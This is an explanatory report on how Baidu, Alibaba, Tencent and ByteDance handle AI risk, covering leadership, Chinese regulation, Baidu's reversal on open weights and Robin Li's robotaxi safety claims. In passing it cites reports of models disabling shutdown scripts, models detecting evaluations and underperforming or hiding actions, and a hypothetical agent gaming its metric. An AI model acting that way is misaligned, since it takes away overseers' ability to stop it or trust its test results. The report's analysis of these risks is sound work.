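# What Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance Say and Do About AI Risk

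## Who leads AI at the four companies, and what counts as a safety position?

Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are four of China's largest internet companies. Baidu grew through search, Alibaba through online shopping, Tencent through messaging and games, and ByteDance through short video. Each now trains its own large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are the incumbents in Chinese AI, unlike start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose main business is building models.

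There was a lot of turnover among the people in charge of those models in 2026. At Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the person running the main language model has had the job for about a year at most. An older remark about AI risk attributed to Baidu or Alibaba may therefore come from someone who has since left, so the speaker and date matter.

### The companies and the people in charge

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and a robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Its AI models are called Ernie (Wenxin in Chinese). In November 2025 Baidu set up one department for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products run on, and another for models tuned to particular business uses. Both report to Robin Li, the co-founder and chief executive, according to *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人* by the technology outlet Leiphone (雷峰网). The first department's original head, Wu Tian, stepped down in May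 2026 and had left Baidu by 29 October, as the reporter 可 (2026) confirmed in *吴甜已离职，百度基础模型进展持续推进* from a post by a Baidu public-relations manager. Sun Tianxiang took over in early July. Sun was born in 1997 and led the work on MOSS, an early open Chinese chatbot model, as a doctoral student at Fudan University. 快科技's *入职20年 百度集团副总裁吴甜离职 97后接棒* (2026) still listed Sun as head of the department at the end of October. Leiphone described Ernie's language models as having fallen behind, and Baidu insiders put much of the blame on the training data.

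Alibaba's main businesses are online shopping and cloud computing, and its models are called Qwen. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, also runs Alibaba Token Hub, a business group formed in March 2026. (A token is a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and cloud companies bill for AI by the token.) On 8 June Alibaba merged its Tongyi model division with a research lab to form Token Foundry, a unit inside Token Hub where Liu Dayiheng leads the Qwen language models. Alibaba announced Liu's appointment just before its cloud conference of 22–24 September, half a year after the previous lead, Lin Junyang, had left, according to a report from the event, *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026).

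Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and one of the world's largest games businesses. Its AI models are called Hunyuan, shortened to "Hy" in recent versions. Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old former OpenAI researcher, joined in December 2025 as chief AI scientist, reporting to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, and heading the language-model and computing-infrastructure departments, according to the columnist 零态LT (2026), in *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边*. In July 2026 Tencent merged the language department with the one for multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video; Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* covered the reorganization in August. Yao still held the top job on 21 November, when the Hunyuan team took questions from developers on Reddit. One developer asked why Tencent's newest model, Hy4, had only 700 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns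 in training) when ByteDance and Moonshot seemed to be heading for 3 or even 5 trillion. The team replied that smaller models could beat larger ones and cost less, according to 黄 (2026), in *像赌一把全押”！腾讯姚顺雨团队深夜问答*. The team does plan a bigger model, however, as Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reported.

ByteDance is the company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. Its research unit, Seed, was set up in 2023 and builds the models for Doubao, a chatbot that had 382 million active users in June 2026, according to the data firm QuestMobile. TechNode reported that Wu Yonghui joined from Google DeepMind in February 2025 to head Seed's basic research, while Zhu Wenjia led the whole unit. By October 2026, Wu was head of Seed. On 5 December, *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) described Zhu as a person responsible for post-training, the stage that turns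 a raw model into a usable assistant. In between, Seed reorganized its foundation-model team, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026).

### Some terms, and four things "safety" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people in general ability. Speakers define these terms differently, so two executives' predicted dates for AGI may not be comparable. Someone who expects AI to level off near human ability has less reason to worry about losing control of it. The researcher jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have started to take AGI seriously but not ASI. Alibaba is an obvious exception, since its chief executive talks openly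 about superintelligence.

Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The companies usually call such models "open source", which strictly would also mean sharing the training data and code. Openness can both help and harm safety. According to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), users can strip out an open model's safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy, but a closed model's safeguards are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit.

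Alignment means making a model act as people intend and within set safety limits. ByteDance uses the word in much this sense, judging by Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*. But in a public talk with Yao in June 2026, Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, used "alignment" to mean matching the style users want, and also getting product and model teams to agree in meetings. The word alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone is working on safety.

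This section distinguishes two kinds of risk. Frontier risk is severe risk from the most capable models: help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Content and compliance risk covers illegal or politically sensitive output, privacy breaches and regulatory violations. According to 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*, Chinese labs have mostly handled alignment inside company-wide compliance departments. The same department therefore often handles both kinds of risk, which also often go by the same name.

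The language adds to the muddle. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and TC260 uses it for a remarkable range of things, including the risk that foreign export controls cut off the supply of chips. Four of its meanings come up again and again with these companies:

- A chatbot is safe if it gives a lawful answer, even when a user has hidden instructions in the question to trick it into a forbidden one.
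- A robotaxi is safe if it recognises a pedestrian in bad light and stops.
- A cloud service is safe if a bank can put customer records through a model without those records leaking out in somebody else's answer.
- A model is safe if it stays under human control. TC260 cites industry reports of models that received a shutdown command and then altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with the task.

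These four kinds of safety have little to do with one another. A perfect driving record for Apollo Go would not show whether Ernie could help someone make a pathogen. So an executive's promise that safety comes first means very little unless it is clear which kind the executive meant.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Speeches are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to read too much into. One example is Yao's talk with Tong on 5 June 2026, at a Tencent conference for users of its cloud and AI services. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* has a machine-translated transcript. Yao said the most important thing was building "a long-term, AGI-based organization in China", and described that organization as a balance of solid model training, good products and exploratory research. Safe deployment came up as one of four directions for future work that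 Yao had listed in a doctoral thesis. The talk shows what Yao chose to tell customers, and in what words, but not what Yao's team does day to day. A leader who doesn't mention a risk may also still believe it is real.

A written policy is worth more if it contains something an outsider can check. The journalist 郑, in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, points to the Responsible Scaling Policy of the American developer Anthropic, which pairs levels of model capability with the safeguards each level requires. A general statement that a company values responsible AI gives outsiders nothing to check, but even a small promise can if it is specific. When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, it wrote that it planned to release the weights and "system cards" within days. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, limits and tests.) Anyone can check whether such a document appears and what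 is in it, but until it does, the promise is only evidence of an intention.

Organisational changes take money and staff time, which makes them harder to fake than a speech. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but who can block a release matters more. ByteDance's safety department, founded in October 2026, has a named head and reports to Wu Yonghui, but the company has not disclosed whether the department can delay a release. These companies also reorganise so often that a new unit may not last long.

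Published test results are the most direct evidence of how a model behaves, but each result applies only to one version, one set of tasks and the conditions the testers chose. A company that runs its own tests can also decide which results to publish. Even a clean result could be worthless as evidence if the model detected the evaluation and changed its behaviour. TC260 notes that some models have done this, lowering their performance or concealing their actions to get a better verdict.

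If these kinds of evidence conflict, a published test that includes its method should usually count most and a speech least. But speeches may be the only evidence of what a leader fears.

### What Chinese rules require

The basic law is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator) and six other agencies brought into force on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and make the provider responsible for what its model produces. Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launching any service that could sway public opinion, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses only in-house.

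The content of the assessment comes from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, and that later became the basis for a national standard. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert the state, terrorism or pornography
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets
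- violations of individual rights, such as privacy and reputation
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services, such as medical ones

Under the 2024 document, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. In a separate check, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

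All of this is content and compliance risk. The 2024 document's general provisions included advice to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but there was no test for any of these. A model could therefore pass without anyone checking whether it gives useful help to someone planning a poisoning. Every lawful public chatbot has to meet the same requirements, so meeting them does not set any of the four companies apart.

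Newer measures reach somewhat further. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidance on AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. According to 郑, users keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and the agent may not exceed its permissions. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, sees a shift this year from regulating AI's content to regulating its actions, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In July an institute under the industry ministry began work on a benchmark that, like the 2024 document, covers 31 risks in five categories. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The dimensions do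 not include weapons or loss of control, and the benchmark is separate from the mandatory assessment.

The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance for companies, covers frontier risk. TC260 issued the first version in 2024 and the second in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version expresses concern about misuse of open models and loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's older preoccupation with information content. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) from 新华网, the state news agency's website. This version sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society, which include the possible escape of AI from human control.

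In the preface to version 3.0, the standards committee TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or its successors, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise described Chinese policymakers as preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers had warned about. Although Beijing has raised the subject, the mandatory assessment still does not test for it, and a company that checks its models for weapons knowledge or resistance to shutdown and publishes the results is doing more than the filing requires.

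## Why did Robin Li oppose open models, and why did Baidu then release its own?

Whether a company publishes a model's weights affects safety and is easy for anyone to check, so it is better evidence of its approach to AI risk than most speeches. For much of 2024, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told staff and conference audiences that open models made little sense. In June 2025 Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5, which Li had described in advance as the company's best model ever. Li's public reasons for both positions were commercial.

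### The reversal, from April 2024 to June 2025

On 11 April 2024, Li told Baidu staff in an internal speech that open-source language models had very little significance (Liu, 2024, *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says*). He said that the open models on the market were often small and lacked large-scale verification, and that the best models in both China and the United States were closed. He also expected closed models to stay ahead for good, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed*. At a developer conference in Shenzhen that month, he made a similar case publicly but conceded that an open model might be cheaper at first (Sun, 2024, *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*).

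Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, was blunter. At the Harvard College China Forum, also in April, he called claims that open models were inferior "nonsense". Observers widely took this as a reply to Li, according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024).

On 4 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Li acknowledged that open models were valuable for academic research and teaching, but still thought closed ones were better for companies trying to save money (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). The fullest record of Li's thinking is the text of another internal session, which Sina Technology obtained on 11 September and which is available in English in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). Asked whether open models were catching up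 and would destroy the business of companies that sold closed ones, Li replied that open models weren't efficient enough, and that closed ones should properly be called "commercial models". Li also predicted that the gaps between models would widen, and said that a company that could always stay six months ahead would win, perhaps with 70% of the market.

In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open model comparable to the leading American ones and reportedly much cheaper, and stock markets fell. On 11 February Li told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that "innovation can't be planned" and that open source "can help you get more attention", Zhang reports in *‘Innovation Can't Be Planned,’ Baidu's Robin Li Says*. A week later, five months after the September remarks, Li explained to analysts on an earnings call why Baidu had decided to open the Ernie 4.5 series.

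Baidu planned to start releasing its models openly on 30 June, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu releases reasoning AI model to take on DeepSeek* (2025). By mid-March it had made its chatbot free, earlier than planned, and built DeepSeek's R1 into its search engine. Baidu released the Ernie 4.5 weights in June as promised.

### Which Baidu models are open in late 2026

The reversal was only partial. Baidu announced its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, in November 2025, but offered it only through its website and cloud service, the technology outlet VentureBeat reported. Baidu's ERNIE Team described how it built the trillion-parameter model, which handles text, images, video and audio, in the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026). Other researchers can learn methods from the report, but they can't run the model on their own machines or retrain it. Baidu also withheld the weights of Ernie 5.1 in May 2026,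 so nobody outside the company could verify its benchmark scores, as the AI news site The Decoder noted.

Baidu returned to open weights in November 2026 with a smaller model, Ernie 5.5 Flash, which has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion of them for each token. The Base version has had only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The Preview version has had further training for coding, office work and agent tasks. Baidu licenses Preview under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially, while Base has its own terms, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

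| Model | Date | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | June 2025 | Yes |
| Ernie 5.0 | November 2025 | No |
| Ernie 5.1 | May 2026 | No |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November 2026 | Yes, on separate terms |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | 24 November 2026 | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |

Baidu also offers open models for narrower jobs, such as generating images and reading text in scanned documents. It lists them beside its *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* collection on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Baidu launched two other specialised Ernie models at its annual conference on 12 November and offers them to businesses through its cloud service, according to 紫牛新闻's *百度世界2026发布多项AI成果* (2026).

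ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) presents the November release as a decisive change of strategy. That seems too strong. Baidu had first changed its mind in early 2025, and since then it had closed two models in a row. (The same article has Li repeatedly calling open-source AI a "wealth trap". That phrase isn't in the September 2024 transcript or in the other reports of Li's speeches cited here, so it is best left alone.)

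### How well Li's arguments held up

Li's most interesting argument was that outsiders' improvements to an open model don't accumulate as they do in open-source software. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux, the open-source operating system, can read the faulty line, correct it and send the correction back, which makes the next version better for everybody. A language model's parameters are billions of numbers, and looking at them doesn't explain "why the parameters are the way they are", as TechNode quoted Li. His example was Llama, Meta's family of open models. Meta encouraged outsiders to contribute data and code but remained the main developer.

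Li was right about the parameters. People who adapt an open model usually end up with their own variant, and the original developer gets no corrected code to add to the next version. But other people can build on a model without understanding its parameters, as Baidu itself did when it put R1 into its search engine. Developers can also build on each other's ideas. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a model that uses multi-head latent attention and DSA, two techniques DeepSeek devised and published that reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts. Strictly, that is a benefit of open research rather than open weights, since a company could publish its methods while keeping its weights private, as Baidu did with Ernie 5.0.

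Li's second argument, about cost, came in two versions. In July 2024 Li said that a closed model was stronger than an open one of similar size, so an open model had to be bigger to keep up, which made it slower and more expensive to run. In September Li said that Baidu's Ernie models kept their GPUs (the chips that run AI models) over 90% busy because many customers shared them, whereas a company that downloads an open model has to find its own GPUs and enough work to fill them. To take an invented example, if two companies pay the same hourly price for a GPU, and one keeps it busy 90% of the time and the other 10%, the second pays nine times as much per answer.

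The arithmetic is right, but it compares shared hardware with private hardware, not closed models with open ones. A cloud company can host an open model for thousands of customers and keep its GPUs just as busy. The July version of the argument described, at best, the models of that year, since publishing a model's weights doesn't make it weaker. DeepSeek's R1 was a counterexample six months later. Even before that, some customers had found open models the better deal. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's website, Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang, found closed models too costly and risky, settled on an open model from Alibaba at the end of 2023, and judged it as accurate as the closed alternatives. Liu is only one customer, but is the kind of commercial user for whom Li said open models had no advantage.

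Li's third argument was that "only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent", and that only a closed model made money. Baidu's later accounts don't fit this argument very well. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan, while revenue from AI applications stayed roughly flat at 2.6 billion, according to Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). A company doesn't need a closed model to rent out computing power. Baidu's chip business, Kunlunxin, even supports competitors' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Tencent's Hy3, according to 卢思叶's *百度李彦宏：目标让文心回到第一梯队* (2026).

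Those figures don't prove that releasing open models makes money, however. Baidu's revenue from outside customers who pay by the token also rose, to more than twelve times its level a year earlier, but the platform they use sells access to closed Ernie models too. The published totals don't show how much came from each model.

Keeping its models closed didn't stop Baidu from losing talent. A senior figure at another AI company says in *百度，站在十字路口* (李艳艳, 2026) that many of the people leading work on ByteDance's Seed and Alibaba's Qwen came from Baidu. Another industry source in the article thought that Robin Li's early refusal to open Ernie had advantages and drawbacks, and that open models had been key to the industry's fast progress over the previous two years.

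Li's prediction that closed models would stay ahead has held up better than his arguments for it. ifanr's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reports that Baidu's new open model placed second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones on a web development leaderboard. Only one open model placed higher, so at least two of the three Chinese models above it must be closed. This is one leaderboard for one skill, but it suggests that some of the top Chinese models are closed. But Ernie was not among the leaders either. TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) reports that Baidu's management promised in August 2026 that Ernie would return to the top tier, which amounts to admitting that it had dropped out.

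### The reasons Baidu gave for changing course

On the earnings call of 18 February 2025, an analyst asked about the strategy behind the decision. Robin Li replied that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", because people try an open model out of curiosity, according to Li Dan (2025), in *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*. He also cited "deep confidence in our technology leadership".

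The first reason, curiosity, is believable. Ernie Bot was China's first answer to ChatGPT, but by the time of the Dubai summit it had only about 12 million monthly users and was behind ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi, so Baidu could benefit from more curiosity about its models. That weak position also makes Li's confidence harder to accept at face value. He had been confident in 2024 too, but at that time he treated a technical lead as something to sell.

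The change is less of a reversal than it looks, because Li said in April 2024, July 2024 and February 2025 that the value lay in applications and not in the model itself. If that is true, a company that gives its model away loses less than Li's other arguments implied, and gets more people building applications on its technology.

Ernie 5.0 doesn't fit this explanation. If the lesson from DeepSeek was to open the *best* models, Baidu stopped applying it within half a year. Most likely, Baidu decides case by case and opens a model when it expects wide use to be worth more than exclusive sales. Its stated aims for Ernie 5.5 Flash Base are also fairly modest: to spare other developers the cost of pre-training and to give researchers a clean baseline for comparing training methods. Li had already conceded in 2024 that open models were useful for similar purposes. On its Hugging Face profile,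 Baidu goes much further, declaring that "true simplicity is rooted in open source".

### Did misuse or loss of control come into it?

The main safety argument against open weights, which appears in China's national framework, is that users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy. Removing them only takes more training, because a model mostly learns to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, and anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. The developer also can't withdraw the model or cut off a user who seems to be planning an attack, as the operator of a closed service could. But outsiders can inspect an open model. *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨* (2025), an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that openness helps a community find and repair flaws quickly and lets independent bodies audit a model for safety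 and accuracy. This helps mainly with accidental flaws and does little about a person who wants the dangerous behaviour.

Li doesn't seem to have used either side of this argument. The best evidence is the September 2024 transcript, because it is complete and the question about open models gave Li an easy chance to raise the subject. Li talked about GPU use, shared research costs and the price of Windows, but didn't mention misuse or loss of control. In the same session, Li described future agents that would use tools independently, reflect and "self-evolve". Li presented this as a stage of product development and gave no warning about it.

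The April 2024 speech is known only from summaries, so Li may have said something about safety that reporters left out. Liu writes that openness reduces Meta's control over security and over making money from Llama, but this is the reporter's background information, not a remark by Li.

Safety was also absent from the case for opening Ernie. In February 2025 Li talked about adoption, and did not argue that outside scrutiny would make the model safer. The subject was familiar in China. *Open-Source AI*, a research report on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website, dates from July 2025, just weeks after the Ernie 4.5 release. It described the dispute over the value and risks of open AI as increasingly fierce, and asked how developers should respond to the safety risks.

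The omission matters most for Ernie 5.5 Flash Base. Baidu released it before any post-training, the stage in which models normally learn to refuse harmful requests, so a malicious user has few safeguards to remove. Baidu's announcement has seven sections, covering topics such as architecture, pre-training and evaluation, but none is about safety. It says that releasing the weights at this stage lets developers choose their own direction and save money.

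Baidu could reasonably answer that the release adds little danger. DeepSeek already has a base model, V4-Flash-Base, that performs about as well as Baidu's on most of the published benchmarks, so someone looking for a model without safeguards hardly needs Baidu's. But this argument holds only while Ernie is no more capable than the open models people can already download, and Baidu says it aims to get back to the top.

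## What does Robin Li consider dangerous about AI?

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, has talked about dangers connected with AI, though safety played no part in his public argument over open models. In his best-documented statements, he names six dangers.

| Danger | Date | Where Li spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ethical norms | 10 March 2019 | Meeting of China's national political advisers |
| An end to innovation | 18 May 2023 | World Intelligence Congress, Tianjin |
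| Poor risk prevention | 26 June 2023 | World Internet Conference dialogue, Qufu |
| Wasted effort on too many foundation models | November 2023 | Industry event, Shenzhen |
| Regulation that lags the technology | 11 February 2025 | World Governments Summit, Dubai |
| A financial bubble | 17 November 2026 | APEC CEO Summit, Shenzhen |

Most of these are dangers to the economy or the AI industry. Li came closest to discussing frontier risk in March 2019 and June 2023, but he did not describe a particular harm either time.

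### Ethics and control, 2018 to 2023

Baidu talked about AI safety years before it had a chatbot. In October 2018 it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI (2018), an international forum on the technology's effects. In its announcement, the forum said Baidu believed it had to ensure AI's "safety and controllability". The examples were about driving. Baidu called "safety and security" its first principle for autonomous cars, and in July 2018 it had published a safety report on Apollo, its self-driving platform. Joining was only weak evidence of caution, because the forum can't delay a member's product.

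The following March, Li himself used his role as a national political adviser to call for government-led research into AI ethics, and said that people could "reap more benefits from AI" only with sound norms, according to Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019). He presented ethics as a way to get more out of AI and didn't suggest it might be a reason to hold anything back.

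In May 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI risk a popular subject, Li told the Tianjin congress that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings (Ma, 2023, *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*). Li didn't deny that innovation was risky, but his comparison is a bit too simple, because people who worry about advanced AI mostly ask for slower development or for tests before release, and neither requires an end to innovation.

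Li may have talked about loss of control that year too, at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Baidu Tech Salon's *How Large Models Are Redefining AI and Shaping the Next Industrial Revolution*, an English summary of the speech, reports that Li warned that AI raises concerns about control and called for countries to write rules together, but it doesn't quote him on either point. It also reports him saying that helping to write the rules is essential for global competitiveness, so the summary is weak evidence that he was worried.

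Li's June 2023 remarks were more practical. He called for legal frameworks and ethical standards, and said developers should prioritize risk prevention through mechanisms that allow experimentation and course correction (China Daily, 2023). This is sensible advice for mistakes a company can notice and undo, but it works less well if the first serious mistake is irreversible, as it could be if a model escapes human control or thousands of people download dangerous weights.

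### Waste, slow regulators and a bubble

In November 2023 Li told an audience in Shenzhen that constantly redeveloping foundation models was "an enormous waste of social resources". He wanted the industry to build millions of applications on a limited number of models (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’*). Baidu had released Ernie 4.0 a month earlier, so it stood to gain if rivals gave up on their own models and built on Baidu's.

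Li has since applied the same complaint to Baidu. On 12 November 2026, at Baidu World, the company's annual conference, he said its engineers had fine-tuned open models for particular business uses, but the results fell behind when the underlying models improved. Baidu then barred its business units from training models themselves, Yicai reports. At the same event Baidu promoted a "token exchange", a marketplace for access to many companies' models, through which it can make money from the glut of models Li complained about in 2023. Li explained that new models now came out almost daily and that buyers struggled to choose between them, according to Caijing's *百度世界2026* (2026).

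When his interviewer in Dubai asked about AI's risks, Li acknowledged concerns about regulatory readiness and the speed of change, according to the World Governments Summit's *Baidu’s Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025). As an example, he said Baidu needed about two weeks to set up its robotaxis in a new city, but regulatory requirements stretched this to six months. This suggests he was concerned about regulation delaying the technology, rather than about a dangerous technology advancing faster than people can control it.

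Asia Business Outlook carries what reads like a rough transcript of the same talk. It puts annual traffic deaths at more than a billion, presumably a slip for a million. The speaker says that people have very little tolerance for robotaxi accidents, and that a serious one "may drag down your technology progress". So the danger is largely that an accident would halt the use of robotaxis. Worrying about this is compatible with caring about lives if keeping robotaxis off the road leads to more deaths, but that depends entirely on the claim that they are much safer than human drivers.

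In his most recent warning, Li told the APEC summit that spending on AI had yet to bring most companies significant gains in revenue or profit, and that unless this changed, the fear of a bubble "could well become a reality", according to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026). The day before, Baidu had reported its sixth consecutive quarter of falling revenue, according to iFeng's *百度CEO李彦宏敲响警钟* (2026).

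In Dubai, Li had defended heavy investment in AI, according to *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025). Five days before the bubble warning, he and Lenovo's chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, had agreed on stage at Baidu World that it was too early to discuss returns on AI spending, according to Yicai. That view and the warning are just about compatible, since one company can wait for its experiments to pay off even if the whole industry can't wait forever. Li also blamed customers more than the technology, saying companies hadn't reorganized themselves to use AI properly, and he remained optimistic about the long term.

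A bubble is close to the opposite of a frontier risk. Investors lose money in a bubble because AI does less than they hoped, whereas the usual fear about frontier models is that they will be able to do too much. On the same APEC panel, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, called safety a crucial challenge as robots spread into more real-world settings. But Li said the most urgent task was finding uses of AI that raise profits, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026).

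### Did Baidu World 2026 deal with frontier risk?

Weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control apparently weren't themes of Li's keynote at the conference. Caijing's long account of the event covers his speech, the new models, chips, agents and robotaxis, but doesn't mention any of these dangers. Neither does TechNode's shorter report, *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026). Someone may have raised the subject in a side session.

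The omission is notable because the keynote was about handing work over to AI. Li said that the number of agents active at Baidu each day had risen from about 5,000 to 37,000 within a year, and that they now completed more than a million tasks a week. He also offered a formula in which measurement plus "looping" equals continuous evolution. If a company gives AI an objective standard and lets it try repeatedly, he said, the company becomes a highly automated system that keeps improving. One Baidu team says that its agent, Dazi, generates 90% of the team's code. This resembles a mild form of recursive self-improvement, since the agent is helping to build the next version of the product, though not necessarily of the underlying model.

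A well-known weakness of the formula is that an AI system may raise the number it is scored on in ways its owner never wanted. A customer-service agent scored on closed complaints, for example, could close them without solving anything. Li presented the loop as a source of productivity, and neither account mentions him discussing how it might go wrong.

### Are Baidu's robotaxis ten times safer than human drivers?

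Li mentioned safety at the APEC summit as a selling point for robotaxis. He said that those in operation had a safety record about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to iFeng's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). The figure in the Dubai transcript from February 2025 is "at least 10 times safer".

In March 2018, before the data existed, Li predicted that self-driving cars would undoubtedly become safer than human drivers and would be on the road within five years (Dou, 2018, *Autonomous Cars Will Be Safer Than Human Drivers, Robin Li Says*). One of Uber's autonomous cars had recently struck and killed a woman in the United States, and Li compared the coverage to a "man bites dog" story (Hiranand, *Baidu defends driverless cars after fatal Uber crash*). He was right about the timing, since Baidu's Apollo Go began fully driverless rides in July 2022 (CleanTechnica, 2026, *Apollo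 Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers*).

The basis for "ten times safer" is much harder to find. iFeng gives no method for the November figure, and neither does Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The best clue is an undated set of Baidu slides on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The slides list "10X" safer than human drivers, no major accidents, and insurance claims at 1/14 of a "human benchmark", but they don't define the benchmark or what counts as a major accident.

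The Dubai transcript compares the insurance claims with those of "a regular taxi or a regular driver's car". These are different groups, since taxis are in city traffic all day while most private cars are parked. Asia Insurance Review's *Baidu founder Robin Li* (2025) gives 1/14 as the ratio of accident rates rather than claims. The two can differ because a company that owns a large fleet might pay for small scrapes itself, which would lower its claims without making its cars any safer.

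Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million km by 31 October 2026, but not all of it was fully driverless. When the second-quarter results came out, the total was over 350 million km, of which over 240 million were fully driverless, according to FintecDaily (2026). For the rest, almost a third of that total, a person who could step in may have been in the car.

Even 390 million km is too little driving to show from deaths alone that robotaxis are ten times safer than human drivers. Suppose that human drivers on these roads killed one person every 100 million km (a made-up round number). Over 390 million km they would kill about four people on average. Cars that were only three times safer would kill 1.3 on average, and would still have about a 27% chance of killing nobody. For cars ten times safer, the chance is about 68%. A record with no deaths would be decent evidence that robotaxis are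 safer than human drivers, but poor evidence of how much safer. The factor of ten has to come from more common events, such as minor crashes or insurance claims, and the missing definitions matter for counting those.

The number is also suspiciously constant. It was ten times in the slides, at 170 million km, and about ten times when Li cited it at 390 million km. If Baidu had recalculated it as new data came in, it would probably have changed a little.

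None of these sources names an outside body that has checked the claim. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has somewhat better evidence. A study it commissioned from the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human-driven cars, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's funding is a reason for caution, but the study has a named author and separates injuries from property damage. Its injury figure is about one-twelfth of the human rate, so Baidu's claim might well be true. But Waymo's result covers only its own cars, and Baidu hasn't shown how it arrived at its claim.

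### Accidents and the Wuhan outage

In July 2024 an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan. The company told Caixin Global (2024) that the car started moving on a green light and had "minor contact" with someone crossing on red. By this account the pedestrian was at fault, though a careful human driver would still try to avoid them.

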